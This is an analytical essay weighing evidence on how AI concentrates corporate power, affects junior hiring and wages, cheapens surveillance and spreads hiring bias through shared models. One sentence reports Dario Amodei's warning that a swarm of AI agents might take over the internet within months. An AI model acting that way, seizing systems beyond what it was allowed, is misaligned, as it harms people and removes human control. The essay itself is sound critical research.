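Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a podcast interview that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power was concentrating in the industry, "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*). In an essay published a month earlier, he warned that fortunes in the trillions would give a few people outsize political influence, and said that he and his cofounders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. His discomfort is useful evidence, since he has little reason to invent it. But AI Now disputes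 that any of this was an accident, arguing in its 2025 report that companies chose to pursue scale and could have developed AI in other ways.

### From money to rules

Federal disclosures show that OpenAI's spending on lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Meta, a much older company, reported about $24 million that year. In August 2025, Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched with more than $100 million in commitments to support candidates friendly to the industry. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor regulating AI, so the leading companies do not all want the same rules.

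AI Now gives particular attention to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required the largest AI companies to document and review their most advanced models. OpenAI lobbied against the bill fifteen months after its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that regulation was "essential". Anthropic first opposed it, then gave it qualified support. Eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom about the danger it posed to California's "innovation economy", and he vetoed the bill.

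This shows that the industry can help stop a rule it dislikes. It is weaker evidence that incumbents get rules written in their favor, because SB 1047 would have burdened only the biggest firms, not their smaller competitors. Newsom said he objected to the bill because it regulated models by their size and cost and ignored how risky their use was. A year later he signed a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans.

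Subsidies are a clearer case. In 2019, Indiana exempted data centers from sales tax on electricity for up to fifty years, while residents pay 7 percent. A local utility estimated that a 1,000-megawatt data center would spend $492.6 million a year on electricity. At 7 percent, the state would forgo about $34 million a year in tax on that site, or $1.7 billion over fifty years. A small company that rents a few servers may gain a little through lower prices, but the owners of the largest data centers gain most. But Indiana passed the law three years before ChatGPT, so companies did not need frontier AI to get the exemption.

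The industry's most powerful political argument may be that restraining American companies while China races ahead seriously harms the country. According to AI Now, companies used a version of it against a federal data protection law and against a package of antitrust reforms in 2022. The argument can also work against them, because officials who treat AI as a strategic asset may restrict its sale. AI Now notes that export controls left the chipmaker Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle deeply unhappy.

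Money can't guarantee election results either. Ortutay reports that Democrats newly elected to Congress in November 2026 were promising to crack down on AI, and that Texas and Georgia, which both offer incentives for data centers, elected governors who had vowed to stop new construction. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Transformer judged that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly. Political influence is probably the least secure step from capable AI to concentrated corporate power, at least when voters are paying attention.

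### The promise of general intelligence

Companies can also protect themselves by promising future benefits. *The AGI Mythology*, which opens AI Now Institute's 2025 report, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that could match people at most intellectual work. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because the promise of a technology that solves everything can justify almost any harm in the meantime. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has dismissed worries about AI's harm to the climate on the ground that people aren't set up to solve climate change and AI has the best chance of doing so. Someone who accepts this will see a data center's emissions as justified by AI's future help with the climate.

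The chapter adds that AGI seems inevitable when each company can say that another will build it anyway, which gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the systems already in use. This apparent inevitability also keeps investors paying for ever more computing. Because AGI has no agreed definition, nobody can show that a company has failed to deliver it. OpenAI and Microsoft defined it commercially, as AI that can create $100 billion in profits.

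The argument has merit, and regulators should be wary of any company that asks for leniency now in return for promised extraordinary benefits later. But the chapter documents what executives say much better than the effect of their statements, and a claim that is convenient for a company can still be true. To show that AGI is remote, the chapter cites a survey of nearly 500 researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76 percent thought scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. Models have improved a great deal since then, and it is unclear how the same researchers would answer now.

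The chapter also concedes, almost in passing, that AGI would further concentrate power in the same few companies if anyone ever achieved it. It should give this point more weight. If AGI would make AI Now's central problem much worse, the institute has a strong reason of its own to find out how likely AGI is, rather than just calling it a myth.

AI Now thinks that talk of existential risk also helps the industry by making AI look all-powerful. But Amodei said on a podcast that "warning about risks is not in our commercial interest". In September 2026 he called for AI development to slow down and said that a swarm of AI agents might otherwise be able to take over the internet within months. Two months later, investors paid more for Anthropic's shares than the company had first proposed. His warnings evidently did not deter them, but nobody knows what they would have paid without the warnings.

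### Cheaper models and open weights

The strongest evidence against this argument concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model trailed by about six months and came from Amazon, so using an open model does not always mean avoiding Big Tech.

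When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared, the programmer Simon Willison noted that it cost half as much to use as Claude Opus 5.5, the only model that scored higher on a widely used index. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, an essay on an earlier version, says that Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi, was competing with Anthropic and OpenAI with "far, far fewer resources". If so, entering the market takes less money than the American companies' spending suggests. That does not make entry cheap, and some of a later entrant's savings may come from copying. AI Now mentions a widespread belief that DeepSeek, another Chinese company, trained its 2025 model partly on output from an OpenAI model.

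Prices are also falling. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $100 today would cost about $7.70 in a year and 59 cents in two. The rate varies widely with the measure used. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to a thousandfold at some levels of performance.

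These figures describe the falling cost of using a model of fixed quality. The cost of staying at the front is rising, with Anthropic's computing bill growing fourfold a year. The first trend may even help to cause the second. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* points out that a company can't hold its lead for long with a model that stays the same, so it must keep building better ones or offer something else, such as closer integration with its customers' software. A business that only needs last year's abilities will find many sellers, but one that needs the best model available has very few to choose from, and competing with those few is getting more expensive.

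AI Now replies in its chapter *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google profit if computing stays scarce, because they control the supply, and also if it becomes cheap, because people use more of it. Economists call this second effect the Jevons paradox, after a Victorian who argued that more efficient steam engines would lead people to burn more coal. The big companies also own the products through which AI reaches customers, such as Google's search engine, Microsoft's office software and Apple's phones. When DeepSeek's cheap model sent Nvidia's shares down almost 17 percent in a day, the shares of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose.

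AI Now's reply deserves some suspicion because it has the cloud companies winning whatever happens, but it could be proved wrong. It would fail if customers ran good models on their own machines, because the cloud companies would then collect nothing for each use. Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier, so the reply doesn't hold for anyone content with that lag. Most businesses may still prefer to rent, for convenience or to get a better model, but they could credibly threaten to leave.

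### Which links need capable AI

Investment and hype can raise the price of entry even if AI isn't capable. Chips and data centers cost the same however well the finished model works, and investors will fund them as long as they expect a return. The political links don't depend on capable AI either. Unprofitable companies can still pay lobbyists, Indiana granted its tax exemption before the AI boom began, and a government can believe it is in a race to AGI even if AGI isn't coming. Brennan and colleagues can therefore say that their conclusions hold "whether or not the technology even works well".

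Dependence requires capable AI only in some cases. A company can bundle a poor AI tool with office software that its customers can't do without, and many will put up with it. But few hospitals or ministries will hand essential work to a system that keeps failing. Capability matters most for controlling prices and access beyond what the nuisance of switching allows. Even then, the leading models must be better than the free ones in ways that customers will pay for, not just capable in absolute terms. A three-month lead may be worth a great deal to a drug company or an army but little to someone summarizing letters.

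How capable AI becomes also affects which companies hold power and for how long. If AI disappoints, AI Now expects the older tech giants to use their data centers for other things and leave utilities and their customers with much of the bill. Anthropic, which has $900 billion of commitments and little to sell besides AI, would be in serious trouble. If AI keeps improving and the best models stay ahead of the open ones, a few laboratories could become as hard to avoid as the companies that now rent them servers.

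## How capable AI harms workers

Critics use "harm to workers" for several things that can happen separately. One is labor displacement, in which machines replace human work. This can happen without dismissals, as when a company stops recruiting junior programmers because software now writes the simple code. People who keep their jobs may still lose pay or bargaining power because fewer employers want to hire them. Their work may also get worse, with tighter targets, closer monitoring or less use for their skills. Critics also count poorly paid data work, in which people label examples or correct outputs to train AI systems, as an example of poor working conditions.

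### Tasks, output and the wage bill

Economists often study displacement with Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's model. It treats production as a list of tasks, each done by workers or by capital (machines and software), whichever is cheaper. Automation moves tasks from workers to capital, which lowers labor's share of income. But it also makes production cheaper, so people buy more, and firms need more labor for the tasks that machines can't do. Technology can also create new tasks for people, which raises labor's share.

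Total wages equal labor's share multiplied by output. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and workers receive 60 percent of them. If automation cuts their share to 50 percent, output must rise to 120 for total wages to stay the same:

0.60 × 100 = 60 = 0.50 × 120

So output has to grow 20 percent before workers as a group break even. If it grows only 10 percent, they receive 55 units, about 8 percent less than before. If new tasks bring their share back up to 55 percent, growth of about 9 percent is enough. Even if total wages hold steady, some workers may lose their jobs while others get raises.

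In the model, mediocre AI can do workers as much harm as more capable AI. Suppose a worker costs $50,000 a year and software that does the same tasks costs $48,000. The employer saves $2,000, which is too little to lower prices much or create work elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo call software like this a "so-so" technology. If the software costs $5,000, the worker still loses the job, but the $45,000 saved can pay for lower prices or new investment, some of which will employ people. However, the cheaper software will probably replace far more workers.

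There is some evidence that AI creates new tasks for workers. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024, all in occupations that AI chatbots could help, such as accounting, teaching and software development. Using chatbots had led to new tasks for about 8 percent of users whose employers did not promote the tools and about 17 percent of those whose employers did. These tasks included checking AI output and writing rules for its use. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* adds that new occupations contributed to job growth in earlier waves of technology, especially where inventions helped workers instead of replacing them. Still, employers who pay people to check a chatbot's drafts presumably hope this takes less time than writing them did.

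### Fewer openings for junior workers

The newest broad evidence concerns AI agents. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) studied 1,784 listed American companies. They tracked weekly agent use with data from OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to more than 400 AI models. They measured a company's exposure by how strongly its share price tended to rise when agent use grew faster, then looked at its job advertisements over the following months. For a company one standard deviation more exposed than average, growth in advertisements was 2.1 percent lower over the next six months and 3.2 percent lower over nine. After Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a programming agent, in September 2025, the six-month difference was 4.7 percent. The decline was in jobs below senior level, with no clear change in senior ones.

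This measure depends on what investors believe, and investors may favor companies that were going to cut costs anyway. Borri and colleagues found no such difference in job advertisements before the release, which reduces this concern. But job advertisements are also an imperfect measure of employment.

Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, used a better method to separate AI's effect from other factors. They studied GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code and answers questions about it, at 5,414 multinational firms. Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Large firms find it easiest to buy new software when an existing contract comes up for review, and these firms had set their review dates with GitHub before Copilot existed. Some firms therefore got a chance to buy Copilot early, and the timing was unrelated to their hiring plans.

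A year after review, these firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still awaiting review, and they were hiring 7.6 percent fewer technical workers. If Copilot caused the whole difference, it cut technical hiring by 29 percent, from about 55 people a quarter to 39, at firms that adopted it because of their review. Departures didn't increase, and total technical staff hardly changed, because a year's hires are a small part of that staff.

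Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40 percent, while Raymond and Dillon detected no decline for experienced ones. But the experienced engineers whom firms hired had more education and about 1.3 more years since their first degree. Hiring of accountants did not fall, so a general freeze on office jobs probably doesn't explain the drop. An experienced engineer who can get simple code from Copilot has less reason to hand the work to a novice, though earlier experiments had found that novices gain the most from AI help, which might have made them more attractive to employers.

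*How Does AI Change Labor Demand* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) found a milder effect when it compared foreign affiliates of companies that had adopted generative AI with similar affiliates of other companies across 41 countries. Junior workers became a smaller share of the workforce at the adopters, but mainly because the adopters employed a larger number of senior workers. A falling junior share therefore doesn't prove that AI displaced junior workers, although it may still mean that the benefits of AI go to people who already have careers.

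### American payrolls and Danish records

Much of this debate began in August 2025 with a study of American payrolls, *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, since updated with data through June 2026 (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The study follows between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month whose employers use the payroll company ADP. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks language models could take over or speed up.

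Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 has fallen about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and risen about 10 percent in the rest. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). In the July 2025 data, the shortfall was 15 percent. The shortfall comes from reduced hiring, as in Raymond and Dillon's study, and appears mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. There is also no sign of job losses across the economy. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent overall.

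Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the shortfall. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but only 9 points after they adjusted for how many people in each occupation had been to college. That adjustment might remove the effect of a separate problem facing graduates, or part of AI's effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach. The gap is also much smaller in a national survey, at about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the ADP data.

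Research described by Brookings found that advertisements for jobs exposed to AI began falling in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and that rising interest rates fit the timing better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and that adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changes it. Both sides are probably partly right. Raymond and Dillon estimate that slumps in particular occupations, unrelated to AI adoption, explain at least half of the drop in technical hiring after 2022.

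In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to official records of pay and hours through December 2024. Workers who used chatbots fared no differently from similar workers who did not, and the estimates rule out average effects on earnings or hours above 2 percent. This held even for daily users. Early-career employment declined in exposed occupations in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

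These results conflict less than they seem to. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the American sample, and a little over half of them were in the most exposed occupations. A 19 percent shortfall in that group is about 1 percent of all employment, which would be hard to see in an average across all ages. But age can't be the whole explanation, because Humlum and Vestergaard looked at early-career workers separately.

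Their data also stop before agents came into wide use. Agents accounted for 0.3 percent of the text that OpenRouter's models processed in January 2025 and 77 percent by September 2026, according to Borri and colleagues.

The choice of comparison group matters at least as much. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations, so they may attribute to AI anything else that hurts young programmers more than young nurses. Humlum and Vestergaard avoid this by comparing workplaces that encourage chatbots with workplaces that don't. But if both kinds hire fewer juniors, perhaps because employers of the second kind expect to use AI soon, the comparison can miss the decline. Firms that adopt AI may also differ from others to begin with. In Raymond and Dillon's data, adopters were already hiring more than other firms before Copilot arrived, so a simple comparison can hide later cuts.

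Raymond and Dillon's method avoids most of these problems, so their study is the strongest evidence that AI reduces junior hiring. But it covers one tool at large firms and doesn't show whether the people those firms turned away find work elsewhere. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, and attributes only part of the rise to AI. In October, the Yale Budget Lab still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*.

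### Pay and the ability to leave

Employees can usually ask for more money when they could easily get another job. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, found that this had become harder for Americans in occupations exposed to generative AI. They compared occupations within the same industry or firm, before and after ChatGPT, in fields such as finance, law and information technology. By 2025, median hourly pay in an occupation at the 90th percentile of exposure had fallen 4.9 percent relative to pay in one at the 10th. For people starting new positions, the relative loss was 10.8 percent by 2026, and it was largest in junior positions, including those held by workers over 40.

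Azar and colleagues found that moves from one job straight to another fell by 2.8 percentage points a year, or 29 percent of their earlier rate. They detected no change in employment, and workers became no more likely to leave for a long spell without work.

They also found that, across their whole sample, a 1 percent pay cut raises the rate of leaving by about 2.3 percent. Among highly exposed workers, this response weakened after ChatGPT. In a textbook formula, a weaker response lowers the employer's most profitable wage. If *s* is the response of departures to pay, then the supply of labor to the firm responds by roughly *e* = 2*s*, and the most profitable wage is *e*/(1 + *e*) of what the worker adds to revenue. With *s* at 2.27, the worker gets about 82 cents of each dollar she adds. If *s* fell to 1.5, she would get 75 cents, even if she worked as well as before and no machine had taken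 over any of her tasks.

In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo Global Management, Edlich and Slok (2026) also report 6.7 percent lower real wage growth in occupations where people use Claude heavily, again with no detectable effect on employment. They put the figure at 24.3 percent for service workers, which is surprisingly large for a technology that so far does mostly office work. They suggest that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down wages, but lower wage growth alone can't show that AI produced any gains.

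Other research has found little sign that AI lowers wages. The Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, found that wage growth since fall 2022 varied little with AI exposure across 205 occupations. In computer systems design, a highly exposed industry, weekly wages rose 16.7 percent, compared with 7.5 percent nationally. Borri and colleagues found no decline in advertised wages, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay.

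Some of this disagreement arises because average pay changes when the mix of workers changes. Suppose a firm has ten senior programmers on $150,000 and ten junior ones on $80,000. If five juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, average pay rises from $115,000 to about $127,000 although nobody has had a raise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to correct for this by looking separately at people who stayed with an employer and at new hires. Among those who stayed, pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, but young people's starting pay showed no obvious relationship with exposure. Azar and colleagues found clear losses in starting pay, but some of their starting pay figures are estimates that a data company built from several sources. The case that AI has lowered pay is therefore weaker than the case that it has reduced junior hiring.

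### Four trajectories of worse work

Payroll records contain little about what it is like to do a job. *Last Place in the AI-First Economy*, a 2026 report by Mateescu, Nguyen and Pinto for the research institute Data & Society, covers that subject. It draws on a review of research and journalism and on mid-2025 interviews with 21 experts on sectors ranging from warehouses to film. The report describes four "trajectories", or ways employers justify AI and build it into work.

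They call the first "weaponized efficiency". Managers choose what to measure, then use AI to demand more of it. Amazon, for instance, simulates its warehouses with artificial data, then uses the simulations to design work and set the standards its workers must meet. Meta executives told employees to use AI to work "five times faster", a figure that looks arbitrary. Some of the extra work also cancels out, as when health insurers use AI to deny claims faster and hospitals use it to write appeals.

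Institutional capture happens when budget cuts leave schools, clinics and public agencies short of staff, and AI companies offer to fill the gap. A recent American law makes people on Medicaid, public health insurance for people with low incomes, prove that they work. The law leaves state agencies with millions of these proofs to process. Companies now sell AI for this work, but some agencies are struggling to get it to help. At California State University, faculty complain that deals with technology companies bypassed the usual decision-making and made academic work worse.

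Mateescu and colleagues use the term "occupational erosion" for companies turning workers' knowledge into training data and then treating their jobs as needing less skill. Startups have built copies of sites such as Gmail and Airbnb to train AI agents to do office work. Voice actors can lease synthetic versions of their voices. Workers have successfully resisted some of these practices. At Politico, an arbitrator ruled that managers had broken the newsroom's union contract by using AI tools that didn't meet journalistic standards.

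The fourth trajectory, racial and structural inequality, concerns which workers these changes affect most. Clerical, care and teaching jobs, which have low status and employ many women and people of color, are frequent targets for automation. Film and television studios' use of AI for entry-level tasks may eliminate the junior jobs through which people from underrepresented groups have usually entered the industry. Employers are also starting to use AI agents to change workers' pay, reassign them or fire them, which makes it hard for workers to know whom to appeal to. Mateescu and colleagues describe the data workers who train AI systems, in the United States and abroad, as exploited.

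These trajectories reinforce one another. A manager who has accepted the efficiency figures will find it easier to use AI in place of missing staff, and a vendor that supplies a whole hospital system helps decide what counts as expertise there.

The framework explains how work could get worse without anyone losing a job, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. Labor advocates and researchers who study workplace harms are well placed to notice them but less likely to hear from contented users. Humlum and Vestergaard heard from many such users, and Danish workers whose employers encouraged chatbots reported larger benefits, including better job satisfaction. Mateescu and colleagues themselves cite a Gallup poll in which workers with more influence over new technology tended to be more satisfied with their jobs. Both findings are consistent with AI improving work for people who can decide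 how to use it and worsening it for those who can't.

### Replacing workers with a poor substitute

Critics who say AI cannot do people's jobs often add that it will take those jobs anyway. Merchant describes stocking makers who were ruined by a machine that made worse stockings, which shows that both claims can be true. Critics still have to explain why an employer would accept worse work.

The simplest explanation is that the employer saves the wages while others bear much of the cost. Suppose a court pays a translator $60,000 a year and could buy software for $5,000. The software's mistakes would cost the court $15,000 in repeated hearings and cost defendants $80,000 in missed deadlines and bad decisions. The court would save $40,000 by replacing the translator, but the court and the defendants together would lose $40,000, before counting the translator's losses. These figures are invented,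 but Wisconsin legislators have proposed replacing human translators in the state's courts with AI.

A defendant can't take his case to a court with better translators, but customers of a competitive business may leave if they notice poor work, which gives the employer a reason to hire people again. Bateman similarly suggested that disappointing AI might do only brief damage. Mateescu and colleagues offer a counterexample from the sociologist Tressie McMillan Cottom. In the 2010s, colleges cut staff on the promise that free online courses would replace professors, and the jobs never came back after the courses went out of fashion.

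The hiring studies give less support to this argument. If employers mainly used AI as a pretext, they would probably cut many kinds of jobs, including jobs that AI can't do. Raymond and Dillon found that firms hired fewer junior workers in roles with a lot of coding, where Copilot was most useful, but not in other technical roles. Borri and colleagues found that exposure to agents running on closed frontier models predicted fewer job advertisements, while exposure to agents on open-weight models predicted little. Employers seem to cut hiring most where the AI is reasonably good. But an average over thousands of firms could easily hide a few that do use AI as a pretext. Mateescu and colleagues accuse Salesforce, Amazon and Walmart of using it as an excuse to lay off tens of thousands of people.

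The evidence better supports a more modest argument, that AI can reduce the number of jobs without doing the whole of any job. If software takes over 30 percent of a ten-person team's work, and demand for that work doesn't grow, seven people can do the rest. A critic could truthfully say that the software was unable to replace any one of the ten, but she would have to concede that it did 30 percent of the work well enough and that better software might do 60 percent.

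The argument may also apply to wages. Azar and colleagues' results are what we would expect if employers could pay people less without replacing them. But the results do not show that managers used AI as a threat, or that such a threat would have been empty.

### How much each harm depends on capable AI

Worse working conditions are the harm to workers that depends least on capable AI. A manager can set an unreasonable target with a crude simulation, and people can do badly paid data work for a model that never turns out to be useful. Workers already experience these harms, although nobody has good figures on how many do. Better AI may add to some of them, since an employer is more likely to let software fire people if it makes few obvious mistakes. It could also reduce the need for simple data labeling, which would eliminate bad jobs but leave the people who did them without work.

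Pay can fall just because workers have fewer other jobs to choose from, or think they do. Employers' expectations about AI could be enough to cause this for a while. A lasting fall is harder to explain unless AI can do part of the work, because otherwise competing employers would have reason to bid wages up again. Researchers have found lower pay in some American data but not in others.

Displacement is the harm that depends most on capability, but its first effects came from tools that were weak by current standards. During the period Raymond and Dillon studied, Copilot mostly completed code and answered questions. The drop in job openings for young people in certain occupations is an observed harm, and a serious one for them.

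Mass unemployment from AI is still a forecast. In 2025, Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. American payroll data showed nothing close to Amodei's figures by June 2026, but agents have spread quickly since then. A critic who ranks discrimination or harm to junior hiring ahead of loss of control is putting an existing harm ahead of a possible one. But an argument based on mass unemployment compares two forecasts, both of which assume that AI will become much more capable.

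## How AI extends surveillance and repeats discrimination at scale

Unlike mass unemployment, surveillance and discrimination through software are already happening, but neither began with frontier AI. Phones, cameras and websites recorded people's habits long before language models could interpret the results, and employers have always been able to discriminate without software. A critic who blames AI for these harms therefore has to show what AI adds to them.

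### The falling cost of analysis

Collecting information about people has been cheap for years. A phone can report its location all day, and a camera records whether or not anyone is watching. Analyzing it was expensive because somebody had to listen to the call, read the messages, notice that two records concerned the same person, and write a summary. Most recordings were therefore never examined, which gave people some privacy that no law guaranteed.

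Language models and related software for speech and images can now do much of this work. In an invented example, if an analyst needs eight hours, at $50 an hour, to turn one person's location history, web browsing and contacts into a profile, then profiling a million people would cost $400 million and occupy 4,000 analysts for a year. If a model could do it for $1 a person, the total would be $1 million. Epoch AI estimates that model prices are falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a year later the same work would cost about $77,000.

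This changes the order of an investigation for states and police. Police have usually needed some reason to suspect a person before having an officer spend a week investigating him. If reading everyone's records takes little effort, they can search first and choose suspects afterwards.

How well that works depends on accuracy. Suppose 100 people in a population of a million are planning violence, and a system that reads everyone's records flags 90 of them along with 1 percent of everybody else. The police then have a list with about 10,000 innocent people on it, and fewer than one in a hundred of the people listed is dangerous. If a better model flags the same 90 but only 0.01 percent of everybody else, the list shrinks to about 190 people, almost half of them dangerous. Far fewer innocent people come under suspicion, but the system still reads a million people's records, and the police have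 a better reason to keep using it. Better translation software would probably have spared the Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested over a mistranslated "good morning" post, but it would also let police read posts in languages that few officers know.

Employers can apply the same tools to the messages, calls and video they already store. According to Bender and Hanna's newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the Distributed AI Research Institute published a report in October 2025 on how Amazon surveils and punishes its delivery drivers. A simple program can compare a van's speed or location with a target, so tracking drivers doesn't require a frontier model. Language models extend close monitoring, and the pressure on pay and conditions that can come with it, to work done mostly in words, such as writing nursing notes or talking to customers at a call center. The newsletter also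 reported in June 2026 that Seattle's 911 service uses AI to process calls. Software that can sort calls by urgency could also sort them by anything else callers mention, though handling emergency calls isn't itself surveillance.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The US government can already buy the data for such profiles. This became an issue in early 2026 in a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department was using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, including on classified networks. Anthropic's contracts had never covered mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, but the department now wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

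In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to let Anthropic's models be used for mass domestic surveillance. He wrote that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, a practice that intelligence agencies admit raises privacy concerns. Powerful AI can combine records that may be harmless alone into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life", automatically and for huge numbers of people. In his view, such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI.

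The department's officials gave a different account, according to the news site Zeale. Sean Parnell, the department's spokesman, dismissed what he called a fake narrative in the media and said the department was asking only to use the model "for all lawful purposes". He said that if Anthropic did not agree by the following afternoon, February 27, the department would end the partnership and label the company a supply chain risk. Emil Michael, an undersecretary, argued that the department would never engage in mass domestic surveillance because it was already unlawful.

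Amodei and Michael may have meant different things by mass surveillance. If Michael had in mind something like warrantless wiretapping, both men could be right about the law, and a promise to obey it would not rule out the purchased profiles that worried Amodei. If Michael meant that the law forbids those profiles too, Anthropic's exception would not have restricted the department any further in practice. The department could still object to a supplier setting conditions on the government. That objection has some merit, because voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the department.

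The talks failed. According to Fortune (2026), President Trump accused Anthropic of endangering troops and ordered the federal government to stop working with it. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced on social media that he was having the company designated a supply chain risk. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* replied that it supported every lawful national security use except the two it had named. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, an opinion essay, says that OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI quickly stepped in to do what Anthropic would not, and that xAI struck a deal to put its model on classified systems. One company's refusal can therefore achieve little when it has rivals, although supplying the department is not the same as agreeing to domestic surveillance.

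Anthropic's exception was also narrow. It protected people inside the United States, but Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. He described what the government could do with purchased records but gave no example of an agency doing it with Claude. Still, he is well placed to know what the model can do, and he risked losing a large customer by saying so. His argument, like the one about corporate power, doesn't depend on misalignment.

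### How bias gets into a decision

Bender and colleagues (2021) described how models pick up associations from text that overrepresents some people. Labels, the answers a model learns to reproduce, can add further bias. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines pymetrics, a company that had job applicants play online games measuring traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in that role from random people in its database. In effect, the label for a good applicant was "resembles the people who already work here". If an employer's past hiring favored one group, and groups play the games slightly differently, such a model can learn to prefer that group even without data on race. The company tried to remove such bias from its models, with mixed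 results.

The wording of a prompt can also affect bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models, including Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1, with job postings in different styles. Models acting as recruiters gave women lower scores when postings used "agentic" language, which stresses drive and independence. The rank-biserial correlation was 0.31, where 0 means no difference and 1 means every comparison goes the same way. Coded language that hinted at exclusion lowered the scores of non-White candidates much more, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.76. Explicit labels stating a candidate's group drove most of these effects. Real applications rarely carry such labels, so the effect in an ordinary hiring system may be smaller.

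Finally, an employer can misuse a reasonable score, for instance by rejecting everyone below a cutoff without a person looking at their applications. The order in which candidates are listed can also affect how they are ranked. In rankings of four candidates, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that whoever was listed first gained about a tenth of a place, an effect at least as large as any racial or gender difference they measured.

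### The same mistake at every employer

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same model and so make the same errors about the same people. If a hiring model is biased, it can lead every company that uses it to turn away the same person, whereas a biased manager can turn that person away from only one company.

Suppose five employers each reject 40 percent of applicants. If they decide independently, the share of applicants whom all five reject is:

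0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.01024

If five employers each reject 40 percent of applicants independently, about 10 applicants in every 1,000 are rejected by all five. If the employers share one model and use it in the same way, they reject the same 400. Each employer's rejection rate is still 40 percent, so nobody could spot the difference by checking one employer at a time. Most real cases fall between these extremes because employers want different things and use different settings.

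Bommasani and colleagues measured this with real applicants. Their data cover about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics screened between 2018 and 2022, submitted by 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. On average, the pymetrics models advised against 41.8 percent of applications, close to the figure in the example. Among people who applied for four positions, the models advised against 10 percent for all four. Independent decisions at the average rate would give about 3 percent (0.418⁴ ≈ 0.03). This comparison is rough because some positions are harder to get than others, but a baseline using each position's own rejection rate was also lower than the observed rate.

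They compared this with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected by every company they applied to matched what independent decisions would produce. The comparison suggests that ordinary hiring was less uniform, but it doesn't prove that a shared vendor caused the difference, because the two datasets differ in many ways, including the kinds of job.

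Only 42 of the 555 pymetrics models served more than one employer. But twelve of the games were the same for every position, and applicants' results were kept for 330 days, so different models often scored the same performance. Bommasani and colleagues also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. Even so, applicants would have needed to apply to 25 positions from a plausible set to bring their chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

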